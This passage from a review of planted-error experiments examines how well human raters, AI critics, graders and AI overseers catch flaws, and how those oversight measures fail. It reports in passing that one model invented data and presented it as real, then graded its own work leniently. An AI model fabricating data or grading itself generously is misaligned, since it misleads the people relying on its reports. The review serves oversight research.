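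Developers given the complete review accepted nearly all of it, and so typically reported every planted issue, which suggests what a better critic could achieve. The review saved them no time, since they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. But every comment was correct, so this condition could not show whether the developers would have noticed a wrong one.

### Exam questions and critiques of critiques

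Later planted-error studies have added little to this comparison. In peer review, Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI reviewers working alone. In radiology, *RadCLARE* compares error rates before and after an AI checker was introduced. This is useful for judging the checker in practice, but the errors are natural rather than planted, and the two periods cover different reports.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave people AI critiques of answers with natural rather than planted errors. They hypothesized that a critique may be easier to check than the work it criticises, and a critique of the critique easier still. For example, a reader who can't verify a long proof might be able to decide whether an objection to one step is right.

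They first tested this without AI. Thirty-two people, mostly experienced data annotators, answered multiple-choice exam questions, critiqued pairs of one another's answers, and then critiqued pairs of critiques. At each stage they gave their own final answer. In mathematics, the accuracy of these final answers rose from 66% when participants answered the questions directly to 83% when they critiqued answers and 91% when they critiqued critiques.

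Someone at a later stage benefits from several people's work, so the researchers also compared each stage with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. The later stage's advantage over the vote was often small. In a test of visual reasoning, critiques of critiques reached 80% and a vote among five plain answers reached 78%, a difference of one question in 64. In Chinese reading, a vote among critiques did exactly as well as critiques of critiques.

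The researchers then used questions that were too hard for most of the participants, with answers and critiques from two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model. These are the percentages of questions that people got right:

| Questions and model | Alone | With two AI answers | With AI critiques as well | With critiques of those critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
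| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques changed the number of correct responses out of 64 by +2, +1, +5 and −2 in the four cases. A percentage based on 64 questions has a standard error of about six points, so these results are compatible with a modest benefit from critiques or with none. When people also saw critiques of the critiques, accuracy fell in three of the four cases.

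### When the critique is wrong

A critic's false alarm does harm if the rater believes it, and researchers disagree about how to measure that harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant. The paper interprets the gap as over-reliance and reports that people who saw a wrong AI answer adopted it more than half the time.

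However, people who adopt a wrong answer might have been wrong anyway, especially on hard questions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, therefore counts over-reliance only when raters make more mistakes with a wrong assistant than with no assistant. By that stricter standard, the 5.3-point rise in the other experiment is not evidence of harm. The fact-checking study also found the opposite problem, with raters rejecting some of the assistant's correct judgements under every form of help. Showing them a debate or only search results made no difference, whether the assistant was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored the material.

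Another way to study misplaced trust is to plant errors in the AI's evaluation instead of in the work under review. *EduPanel* did this with its AI judge of teaching videos. Experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, so they offered some protection against the judge's gross mistakes but much less against moderate ones. Researchers could test critiques the same way, by inserting a false comment among true ones and counting how many raters keep it.

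Individual raters may also differ greatly in how much they trust an AI system. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied specialists who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings with AI help. By the paper's measure, the median specialist moved 46% of the way towards the AI's markings, with a range from 10% to 78%. Some accepted the AI's false alarms. A group average can hide the difference between a rater who accepts nearly everything and one who gains almost nothing from the help.

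Even an expert's agreement with a critique is weak evidence that the critique is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written comments on published papers. The study lists 40 cases in which they judged the AI correct without giving a specific reason, sometimes writing only a remark such as "Good catch". They may have checked those comments carefully or agreed quickly, and nobody can tell which without a reference description.

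### When the critique is incomplete

A critique can also do harm even when all its comments are correct, if the rater treats it as a complete list and stops looking. The results of Tufano and colleagues suggest that this happens. Developers working alone reported 7.7 issues each, while those who started with ChatGPT's review kept 7.1 of its issues and added about 4.7 of their own. As a group, the unaided developers commented on 484 different lines of code and the assisted ones on 371, because the assisted developers tended to stay near the lines ChatGPT had flagged.

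Some of the reduction is harmless, since developers don't need to write down issues that are already on the list. The planted issues allow a better estimate. If developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments, which covered 42% of the planted issues, they needed to find only about 14% of the issues it had missed to reach 50% (0.08 / 0.58). This figure is rough because it mixes a mean with a median. It also doesn't prove that developers searched less, because the issues ChatGPT missed may have been hard for people as well. Settling this would require the rate at which unaided developers caught those same issues.

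Reporting that rate separately is important because an overall improvement can conceal a loss. Suppose that a much better critic covers 80 of 100 planted errors, with these invented results:

| | Caught by unassisted raters | Caught by assisted raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 errors the critic mentions | 40 | 76 |
| 20 errors the critic misses | 6 | 2 |
| All 100 errors | 46 | 78 |

Assistance raises the detection rate from 46% to 78%, which would be a worthwhile gain. But of the 22 errors that assisted raters miss, the critic also misses 18. A model trained on these raters' feedback would face much less pressure to avoid the kind of error the critic misses than a model trained on feedback from unassisted raters. McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings could harm training.

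A shared critic also reduces the benefit of asking several people. If three unaided developers each catch 50% of the issues independently, together they catch 88%. If all three start from the same review, which covers 42%, and each independently finds 14% of the rest, together they catch only about 63%. Both figures are too high because real reviewers overlap more than this calculation assumes, but adding reviewers does not remove the overlap created by the shared review.

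Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the developer has submitted their own. Developers may not like this. In a field experiment at WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one that answered questions on demand, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Preference is a poor guide here, because a list of issues may make the work feel easier by discouraging developers from searching for problems themselves.

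Early stopping is less of a danger when reviewers have a fixed list of things to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for legal documents in debt cases, where reviewers must verify a set of requirements, such as the debtor's address and the balance owed. Assisted reviewers made 62% fewer errors on the balance and 48% fewer on the address. They generally raised fewer false alarms, with no sign that they missed more real problems. A reviewer with a fixed list has to answer every question on it, whether or not the assistant found a problem. A developer reviewing a program has no such list and can't tell from a critique with six comments whether there is a seventh problem.

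By varying when raters see the critique, an experimenter can measure both how much it helps them and whether it makes them stop searching early. One group would review the work without the critique and submit its findings, then receive the critique and revise them. A second group would have the critique from the start. The first group's original findings give the unassisted detection rate, and its revisions show what the critique adds. If the second group catches fewer of the errors that the critique omits than the first group does, seeing the critique early has made raters stop searching sooner.

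## Tests of AI critics and graders with planted errors

Raters who start from a critique tend to miss the errors that the critic missed, so it matters how many planted errors critics catch on their own. In 2024, two AI critics caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. Later experiments mostly compare AI systems with one another. Detection rates in these experiments range from almost nothing to over 80%, partly because the researchers worded their instructions differently.

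### CriticGPT against contractors

McAleese and colleagues had contractors, CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT review code with planted bugs. Other contractors then judged whether each critique named the planted bug. They had a description of the bug but did not know who or what had written the critique. Both models caught many more bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each item.

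The gap is more striking because the planting process probably favoured people over the models.

After reading the human critiques, the researchers gave three reasons for the gap, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments. They sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. Some of the bugs were also hard to spot.

If the number of comments was the main reason for the gap between people and models, the result is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, since a longer critique is more likely to name the planted bug even if its individual comments are no better. In its usual configuration, CriticGPT made about four comments per critique. McAleese and colleagues did not compare people and models on critiques of equal length, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained. Paying contractors for each valid bug they found might have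 closed part of it.

The contractors were also typical raters from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training feedback, rather than the best available programmers. The researchers thought that some people could surely have beaten the models, but typical raters are the right comparison for judging the quality of RLHF data.

Training a model to write critiques helped it catch planted bugs more than a moderate increase in size would have. McAleese and colleagues compared trained critics of several sizes with versions of ChatGPT that lacked this training. From the trend, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computing power used in a model's initial training) to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT, though they call this extrapolation naive. The estimate is also based on the kind of bug CriticGPT was trained on, since contractors had planted most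 of the bugs in its training data too.

Those planted bugs seem to have been essential to the training. Critics trained only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code did far worse on both natural and planted bugs. The researchers suspect that raters without a reference description disagreed too often about which critique was better, making the training signal too noisy.

### Twelve AI reviewers and 357 planted errors

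CriticGPT reviewed short blocks of code, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI reviewers on whole papers, using the 357 errors they had planted in 30 preprints. They say earlier tests of this kind, including FLAWS, PaperAudit-Bench and a pilot of AI reviewing at the AAAI-26 conference, used only machine-learning papers. None of the three graded the severity of its errors or fully measured false alarms on clean papers.

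Six of the twelve reviewers were single calls to a language model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers with a short prompt requesting a referee report, and with a long prompt containing almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Two more reviewers used Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available AI reviewers. The last was Skepthical, which the researchers built. It uses models from three companies and has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues.

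On astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 70.6% of the planted errors and GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 61.3%, a statistically significant difference. On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% and Skepthical found 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 15 papers per field, most of these rates have a margin of error of five to nine percentage points.

Two of the public reviewers, both small models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers, found less than 3% of the errors in either field. The third, from Stanford, reviewed only the astrophysics papers and found 40.7%.

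#### How much depends on the prompt

The researchers later added a medium prompt of 471 words, which named the four kinds of error with a brief example of each. These are the percentages of planted errors that each system found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second:

| Reviewer | Short prompt | Medium prompt | Long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 / 63.9 | 68.9 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
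| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 | 52.5 / 65.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 / 11.1 | 20.9 / 48.9 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) | 28.8 / 34.4 | 53.1 / 66.7 | 61.0 / 73.3 |

With the short prompt, the best of the three models reported about five times as many of the planted errors as the worst. It may not have been five times as good at detecting them, because the prompt told the models to write "as if you were a journal referee", and referees rarely list typos or a discrepancy in the second decimal place. A model could have detected such an error and reasonably left it out, just as some of the *BMJ*'s human reviewers stopped once they had enough to reject a paper.

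Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fit this explanation. It had planted 180 errors in machine-learning papers, but in separate runs with the short prompt it found only 20 of them (11.1%). With the long prompt, which described what to look for, it found about 92 (51.1%), so much of the shortfall came from the instructions. Planting an error is also much easier than finding one, because the planter chooses a single place to damage while the reviewer has to check everything.

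Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on which prompt GPT-5.5 is given. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical led by nine points when GPT-5.5 had the long prompt. With the medium prompt, GPT-5.5's detection rate rose to 68.9%, and Skepthical's lead shrank to 1.7 points, which is not significant. But GPT-5.5 also raised more false alarms with the medium prompt, which detection rates don't measure. On clean copies of the astrophysics papers, 17.1% of its complaints were false with the medium prompt, compared with 3.4% with the long one.

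#### Tools that the reviewer doesn't use

Access to tools alone did not help. With the short prompt, Claude Code read the paper and replied without running any code, and it found fewer errors than the same model in a single call. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of their numerical errors, more than any other system.

Claude Code could also download the cited papers, but it never did, even with the long prompt. Skepthical's citation module has to download them. Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, and no other system found more than 29%. In machine-learning papers, Skepthical found 53.3%, but three systems that had not opened the cited papers found between 57.8% and 60.0%.

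Zubeldia and colleagues suggest two explanations. More of the machine-learning errors were detectable from general knowledge of the field, and the models seem to have learned that field's papers better. A reviewer who remembers a cited paper's findings has less need to open it. A detection rate for citation errors therefore depends partly on how well the reviewer already knows the literature, and it may not carry over to another field.

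Skepthical still missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, mostly because its citation module never selected the altered claim for checking. To limit costs, the module first selects at most ten claims per paper, then up to three more that look suspicious.

Skepthical's specialist mathematics module extracts formulas and checks them with computer algebra. Its section of the review included only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found in astrophysics. Language models reading the whole paper found most of the others. These counts are approximate because they come from a single pass by Claude over the reviews.

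#### Results by severity

Detection was generally higher for blatant errors than for subtle ones, but it did not always rise steadily in between. These are average detection rates for all the systems except the two small models that found almost nothing:

| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
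| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numerics | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

In machine learning, the upward trend is statistically significant for citations, numerics and mathematics, but in astrophysics it is significant only for citations. General issues do not follow this trend in either field. The "subtle" ones include typos and repeated words, which a language model spots easily. The "clear" ones include a reference to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper, which a reviewer can confirm only by searching the whole paper.

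In astrophysics, the systems found 54% of the subtle numerical errors but only 24% of the blatant citation errors, so an overall detection rate depends on the mix of errors the experimenter chose. If citation errors had made up half of the astrophysics set instead of a quarter, every system would have scored lower, and Skepthical's lead would have been larger.

#### Results on clean copies

The twelve systems also reviewed a clean copy of each paper. Zubeldia and colleagues report what share of each system's complaints about these copies were clearly false. This is a share of complaints rather than of clean copies, so it can't be combined with the detection rates to calculate sensitivity (d').

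For Skepthical, 2.8% of 106 complaints in astrophysics and 4.0% of 99 in machine learning were false, or about seven false complaints in 30 papers. Most of the other systems had false-complaint rates below 10%.

The share of a system's complaints that are false can rise even when it makes fewer false complaints. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false complaints out of 131 with the short prompt and 9 out of 69 with the long one. False complaints fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per paper, but their share rose from 9% to 13% because the long prompt mainly removed general comments, which are rarely wrong.

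Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the larger models and agents, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and they made up half of all false complaints. The researchers' method is also weakest here, because they used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were false. If the module misreads a formula while reviewing a paper, it may misread it again when judging the resulting complaint and count the mistake as a valid objection. It has no such tendency to repeat a rival system's mistakes, so the method could make Skepthical look more reliable than it is. An independent checker would have avoided this problem.

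### Graders that give marks

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, seven models graded a project with planted errors, and only invented data lowered the marks substantially. The marking scheme could produce this pattern even if the graders had noticed all six other errors.

The scheme has 26 items. A few serious breaches, including using simulated data in place of real data, reduce the whole mark to zero, while other errors can lower only the marks for the items they affect. An average item is worth about 4% of the total, so a grader who notices an error and gives no marks for one item lowers the total by about four points.

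That is no larger than the variation between repeated gradings. When the same model graded the same project three times, its marks differed by almost four points on average. A single mark therefore can't show whether a grader caught an error or was slightly stricter that time. Averaging many gradings would reduce the noise but wouldn't show which error the grader had noticed. The graders in this experiment also wrote a comment on each item, and comparing those comments with a reference description is a better test of detection.

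The graders also used the scale very differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the submissions in its main runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 never gave a first submission more than 94%. A rule that counted an error as caught whenever the mark fell below, say, 95% would make Opus 5.5 appear to catch every error.

Some graders were lenient even about data that a model had invented unprompted. Claude Haiku 4.5 often made up data and presented it as real, and 15 of its 21 first submissions got zero for this reason. When all seven models graded those 21 submissions, GPT-6 Sol gave them an average of 0% and Opus 5.5 gave them 2%, but Haiku 4.5 gave its own work 54%. The planted-error test used a single project, so it can't show how often each grader would miss invented data in other projects.

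### Wrong reasoning behind a right answer

A solution to a mathematics or engineering problem can reach the right answer through an invalid step, which a grader who checks only the final answer will miss. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026), in *ENGTRACE*, tested whether language models detect such steps. The researchers planted one error in each of 120 sound solutions to engineering problems. In 60 of them, they changed one digit of an intermediate result. In the other 60, they misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any number.

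One of their problems, with simpler numbers, shows how a solution can state a false rule and still get every number right. A pumping station stops as soon as any of its three pumps fails. The pumps fail at random, at rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 per 1,000 hours. The rates add up to 1.0, so the station runs for 1,000 hours on average. Suppose the solution reads "The station lasts as long as its longest-lived pump, so we add the three rates." The reason is false, because the station lasts only as long as its shortest-lived pump.

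#### The paired rule

Gull and colleagues showed each model the altered step and, separately, the original. They counted an error as caught only if the model flagged the altered step and not the original. A model that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

The rule still credits some lucky hits. If a model flags altered steps with probability a and original steps with probability b, independently, it gets credit with probability a(1 − b). A model that flips a coin for every step would get credit for 25% of the errors. To correct for this, an experimenter can subtract the share of pairs in which the model flagged only the original step, which is b(1 − a). The difference is a − b, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for the coin-flipper.

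The results for the misstated rules did not need this correction, because the models raised no false alarms on the original steps. But none of the four models labelled more than about a third of the 60 misstated rules as errors, even though the prompt included the steps of a correct solution for comparison. One model's count rises to 33 if its uses of a vaguer label, "Other", are included.

A hit rate of a third with no false alarms may reflect reluctance to flag errors more than inability to detect them. If a model flagged 20 of 60 altered steps and none of 60 original ones, the log-linear correction gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a criterion of about 1.4, though both figures are rough with no false alarms in only 60 trials. They would mean the model can distinguish sound steps from unsound ones fairly well but flags a step only on strong evidence. The prompt may have encouraged this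 caution. It included an instruction to label a step "Alternative Correct" if it was factually correct but took a different path from the reference solution, and a model might have treated a misstated rule as a loose paraphrase. Running the same pairs with an instruction to flag any doubtful statement would show how much of the low hit rate is due to caution.

Gull and colleagues also used programs to check the numbers in each solution. As expected, these programs caught none of the misstated rules, since the numbers had not changed. A similar weakness affected a grading method that first matches each step to the reference solution and sends only the unmatched steps to a panel of models. Steps with a changed rule but the same numbers were no more likely to reach the panel than the original steps.

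#### Planted errors for the experts

The same project used planted errors to check its human experts. Fifteen engineers, three from each of five branches, reviewed the templates used to generate the benchmark's problems. Each engineer's set contained four planted errors, and the engineers knew that there were some but not where. They correctly rejected the planted errors in all 60 cases.

This perfect score was due in large part to the procedure. Before seeing the solution to a template, each engineer had to solve one of its problems by hand, and the software then reported whether their answer matched the solution's to within 1%. All the planted errors were wrong constants, unit conversions, signs or printed results, most of which would also make the final answer wrong. The two results suggest that having people work out the answer first is a good way to catch wrong numbers. They do not show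 that engineers are better than models at finding the same errors, because the misstated rules given to the models left the answers intact.

### When a model decides whether the error was found

The detection rates for critics all depend on judging whether a comment describes the planted error. In the CriticGPT study, people made these judgements, and they agreed with one another more often about this than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. But human grading is slow and expensive, and McAleese and colleagues used GPT-4 instead when they evaluated the critics trained without planted bugs.

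Zubeldia and colleagues used models to make all 4,084 of these judgements. Three models from different companies compared each review with the record of the planted errors, and the majority verdict was used. If the verdicts were split or uncertain, one of the three models judged the case again with access to the full paper. All three initially agreed in 93.5% of cases, and the second check reversed only 2.7% of the verdicts.

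Agreement between models shows that they apply a similar standard, but that standard could be too generous. If a review says that "several numbers in the abstract need checking", all three models might credit it with finding a specific wrong number. To test for this, one of the researchers judged every review of a randomly chosen astrophysics paper, without knowing the models' verdicts or which system had written each review.

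The researcher and the models agreed in 127 of 132 cases (96%), but most of those cases were easy ones in which the review had clearly missed the error. In all five disagreements, the models credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The models had credited 46 detections in total, so about one in nine was doubtful. If the same share of Skepthical's detections in astrophysics were wrong, its detection rate would fall from 71% to 63%.

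An equal reduction for every system would leave their order unchanged. The order could change if models give undeserved credit mainly to long reviews, which contain more comments that might be mistaken for the right one. One paper and one human judge are not enough to tell. Even the overall share of wrong credits is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 24%.

The results also depend on which models are on the panel. When the researchers removed Google's model and required the other two to agree, Skepthical's rate in astrophysics fell to 63.3%, and its lead over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt shrank from 9.3 points to 2.6. They found no sign that models favoured reviews written by models from the same company. On average, a model counted slightly fewer detections in those reviews than the other two models did.

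Models agree with each other much less when they have no reference description. Two models' verdicts correlated at about 0.9 when they decided whether a review had found a planted error, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general complaint about a clean copy was valid. Nobody compared the verdicts on general complaints with a person's, so the figures for false complaints are less certain than the detection rates.

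Modest human checking would make model-judged results much easier to trust. If people rechecked 400 detections chosen at random from all the papers and systems and found one in nine wrong, the margin of error on that share would be about three percentage points. Sampling enough detections from each system would also show whether some systems are wrongly credited with detections more often than others.

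## Experiments that count false alarms and nitpicks

A critic with a high detection rate can look much worse once a study also counts its false alarms and nitpicks. In the CriticGPT study, both AI critics caught more planted bugs than the contractors did. But when reviewing code with naturally occurring bugs, the contractors produced far fewer nitpicks and false alarms than the AI critics.

### How contractors scored complaints about code

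McAleese and colleagues ask which of two critiques of a buggy program is better. One describes a serious bug correctly but also makes a false claim, while the other makes two minor quibbles and no errors. A single mark for quality would mix up these strengths and weaknesses, so contractors answered separate questions, each on a seven-point scale:

| Question about the critique | 1 means | 7 means |
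| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it name the bug in the reference description? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Problems missing | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

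Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side. The researchers compared ratings within each set of four because people use a scale more consistently within a set than across different tasks.

Nitpicks and fake problems can be hard to tell apart, as one of the paper's sample critiques shows. A user wanted a function that opens files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name, and CriticGPT correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, on the grounds that this "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". One rater might call this a nitpick, because the restriction is real but the user never asked to write to files, while another might call it a fake problem, because read-only access is not a vulnerability.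 McAleese and colleagues say only that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other points.

Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique named the planted bug than about nitpicks or missed problems. This disagreement pulls measured nitpick rates towards the middle, which makes critics look more alike than they are. If 80% of critic A's critiques and 40% of critic B's contain a nitpick, and raters answer correctly 80% of the time, they will report nitpicks in 68% of A's critiques and 44% of B's, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 24. Rating more critiques would not restore the gap, but taking a majority vote on each critique would help. The critics' ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences between them, unless raters share a bias, such as treating every obscure claim as fake.

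The wording "at least one" also favours short critiques. If each comment has a 20% chance of being a nitpick, 36% of two-comment critiques will contain at least one, compared with 59% of four-comment critiques.

On natural bugs that earlier raters had caught, contractors working alone had the lowest rates of nitpicks and fake problems, followed by contractors working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and then ChatGPT. Contractors working alone probably did better partly because they made fewer comments, which is also the main reason they caught fewer planted bugs.

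### Trading coverage against false claims

CriticGPT's critiques consist of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. To control how many comments it made, McAleese and colleagues used a method they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on a reward model trained to predict contractors' overall ratings of critiques, and the contractors had been told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and avoided nitpicks. The search works as follows:

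1. The program starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces CriticGPT to quote a passage and comment on it. CriticGPT writes four alternative critiques from this point.
2. The reward model scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from each of these two, along with any closing paragraph that quotes nothing. It then opens another quotation, and CriticGPT writes four continuations of each.
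4. The program again keeps the best two and continues until it has completed four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each later round eight, for a total of 28.
5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

The bonus determines how far the reward-model score may fall in exchange for another comment. Imagine that the search has produced three critiques with these invented scores:

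| Comments | Reward-model score | Total with bonus 0.1 | Total with bonus 0.3 | Total with bonus 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | **2.3** | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **3.3** |

A small bonus selects the two-comment critique and a large one selects the six-comment critique. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which gave averages of two, three, four (the usual setting) and five comments per critique.

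Plotting the share of comprehensive critiques against the rate of spurious claims (nitpicks and fake problems) gives a curve. Larger bonuses produce critiques that miss less but contain more spurious claims. Moving along this curve is like changing the criterion in signal detection theory, because only the critic's threshold for reporting a problem changes. Training can move the whole curve. Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims and caught more natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. The search made standard ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no bonus brought its spurious claims down to CriticGPT's lowest rates.

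Teams of contractors and CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than a model would at the same level of coverage. This suggests that people can tell some of CriticGPT's good comments from its bad ones. However, the contractors who graded the critiques came from the same pool as those in the teams. If a team member deleted a true comment because it looked wrong, a grader might have made the same mistake and credited the team with removing a fake problem.

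#### Which point on the curve is best?

McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance would be best for training. Testing this was too expensive, because it would have meant collecting a separate set of human feedback at each point on the curve, training a model on each set and comparing the results.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and propose a formula for deciding when a comment is worth showing to a developer. Its expected value is

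P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a caught bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. A nitpick that saves only two minutes is not worth showing even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes 10 minutes.

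The right balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms depends on who receives the complaints. Trębacz and colleagues let their deployed reviewer miss some flaws to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They consider over-sensitivity acceptable in the automated checks that help train code-writing models, though they warn that a model trained too hard against such checks may become overly cautious. Their reasoning leaves the right balance for CriticGPT open, since its critiques help people produce training data. These people have to spend time checking each complaint, and any false alarm they believe ends up in the data.

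### CR-Bench and the usefulness of comments

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, used historical bugs instead of planted ones to measure how much AI code reviewers find and how much noise they produce. They took the bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source projects and the code changes that fixed them. They traced each fix back to the pull request (a proposed code change) that introduced the bug, and had a language model discard bugs that a careful review could not have caught. They ran their tests on 174 cases that they had also checked by hand.

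Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted every comment into one of three classes. A bug hit identifies the known bug, a valid suggestion makes another sound point, and noise is wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. From these counts the researchers calculated

usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / noise.

The two measures contain the same information. If U is the usefulness rate, the signal-to-noise ratio is U / (1 − U), so a rate of 50% means a ratio of 1.

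The researchers tested two models, each in two set-ups. In the single-shot set-up, the model reviewed the change once. In the Reflexion set-up, it went back over its own review to look for missed bugs, with the instruction "When in doubt, KEEP the issue." The last column here follows from the paper's figures:

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Precision (bug hits / all comments) | Usefulness rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise comments per pull request |
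| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, single-shot | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, single-shot | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 | 4.5 |

With GPT-5.2, Reflexion found 10 more of the 174 bugs, a gain that could be due to chance, and added about 16 noise comments for each extra bug. With GPT-5-mini, it found 16 more bugs and added about 35 noise comments for each.

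The measure determines which GPT-5.2 set-up looks better. Reflexion has the higher precision because it made fewer comments and more of them named the known bug. The single-shot set-up has the higher usefulness rate because it produced many more valid suggestions and less noise.

These suggestions may include many nitpicks, because Sonnet 4.5 was told to count a valid point about style as a valid suggestion, although the paper's definition of noise includes insignificant comments. Sonnet 4.5 also received the comment, a description of the known bug and the files changed in the fix, but not the code change under review. It could therefore match a comment to the known bug fairly well, but it may have had to judge other comments by whether they sounded plausible.

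### Separating sensitivity from the criterion

CR-Bench has no bug-free pull requests, so it can't provide the false-alarm rate needed to calculate sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c). Studies of AI overseers and of people taking AI advice have estimated both measures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, planted errors in recommendations. Benk and Miller used word puzzles, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed earlier experiments on AI advice.

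| | Who judged what | What counted as a hit | Planted errors? | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Five language models judged restaurant recommendations | Rejecting a flawed recommendation | Yes | c fell; d' showed no clear change |
| Benk and Miller | 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a theme | Reporting a theme that was present | No | c fell; no significant effect on d' |
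| Berger and colleagues | 1,229 people decided whether to follow AI advice | Following correct advice | No | Explanations changed neither c nor d' consistently |

#### Accounts of checking shown to AI overseers

Chen and colleagues tested whether an AI overseer becomes more gullible when an answer comes with a "procedural trace", an account of how carefully the assistant checked it. In one of their 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The flawed recommendation names a restaurant that is too expensive, and one of the reviews shown to the overseer always reveals the problem. The sound recommendation names a restaurant that meets all three requirements. The conditions ranged from no trace to a detailed list of checks in which the assistant specifically claimed to have verified the requirement that the flawed option breaks.

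When the reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described, overseers given a detailed trace rejected more recommendations, not fewer. They rejected all of the flawed ones, up from 98.6% without a trace, but also 60% of the sound ones, up from 39%. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d' rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, which by itself would have suggested that the overseers had become worse at finding errors.

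The false-alarm rates are more reliable evidence than the values of d' and c. Each hit rate comes from about 285 judgements, so the overseers missed four errors when they saw no trace and none when they saw a detailed one. Those four misses account for more than half of the reported fall in c, and the d' of 2.66 depends on the correction for a hit rate of 100%. A true miss rate of about 1% could also produce no misses in 285 judgements, and it would put d' near 2.1. Harder errors would better test whether traces affect sensitivity.

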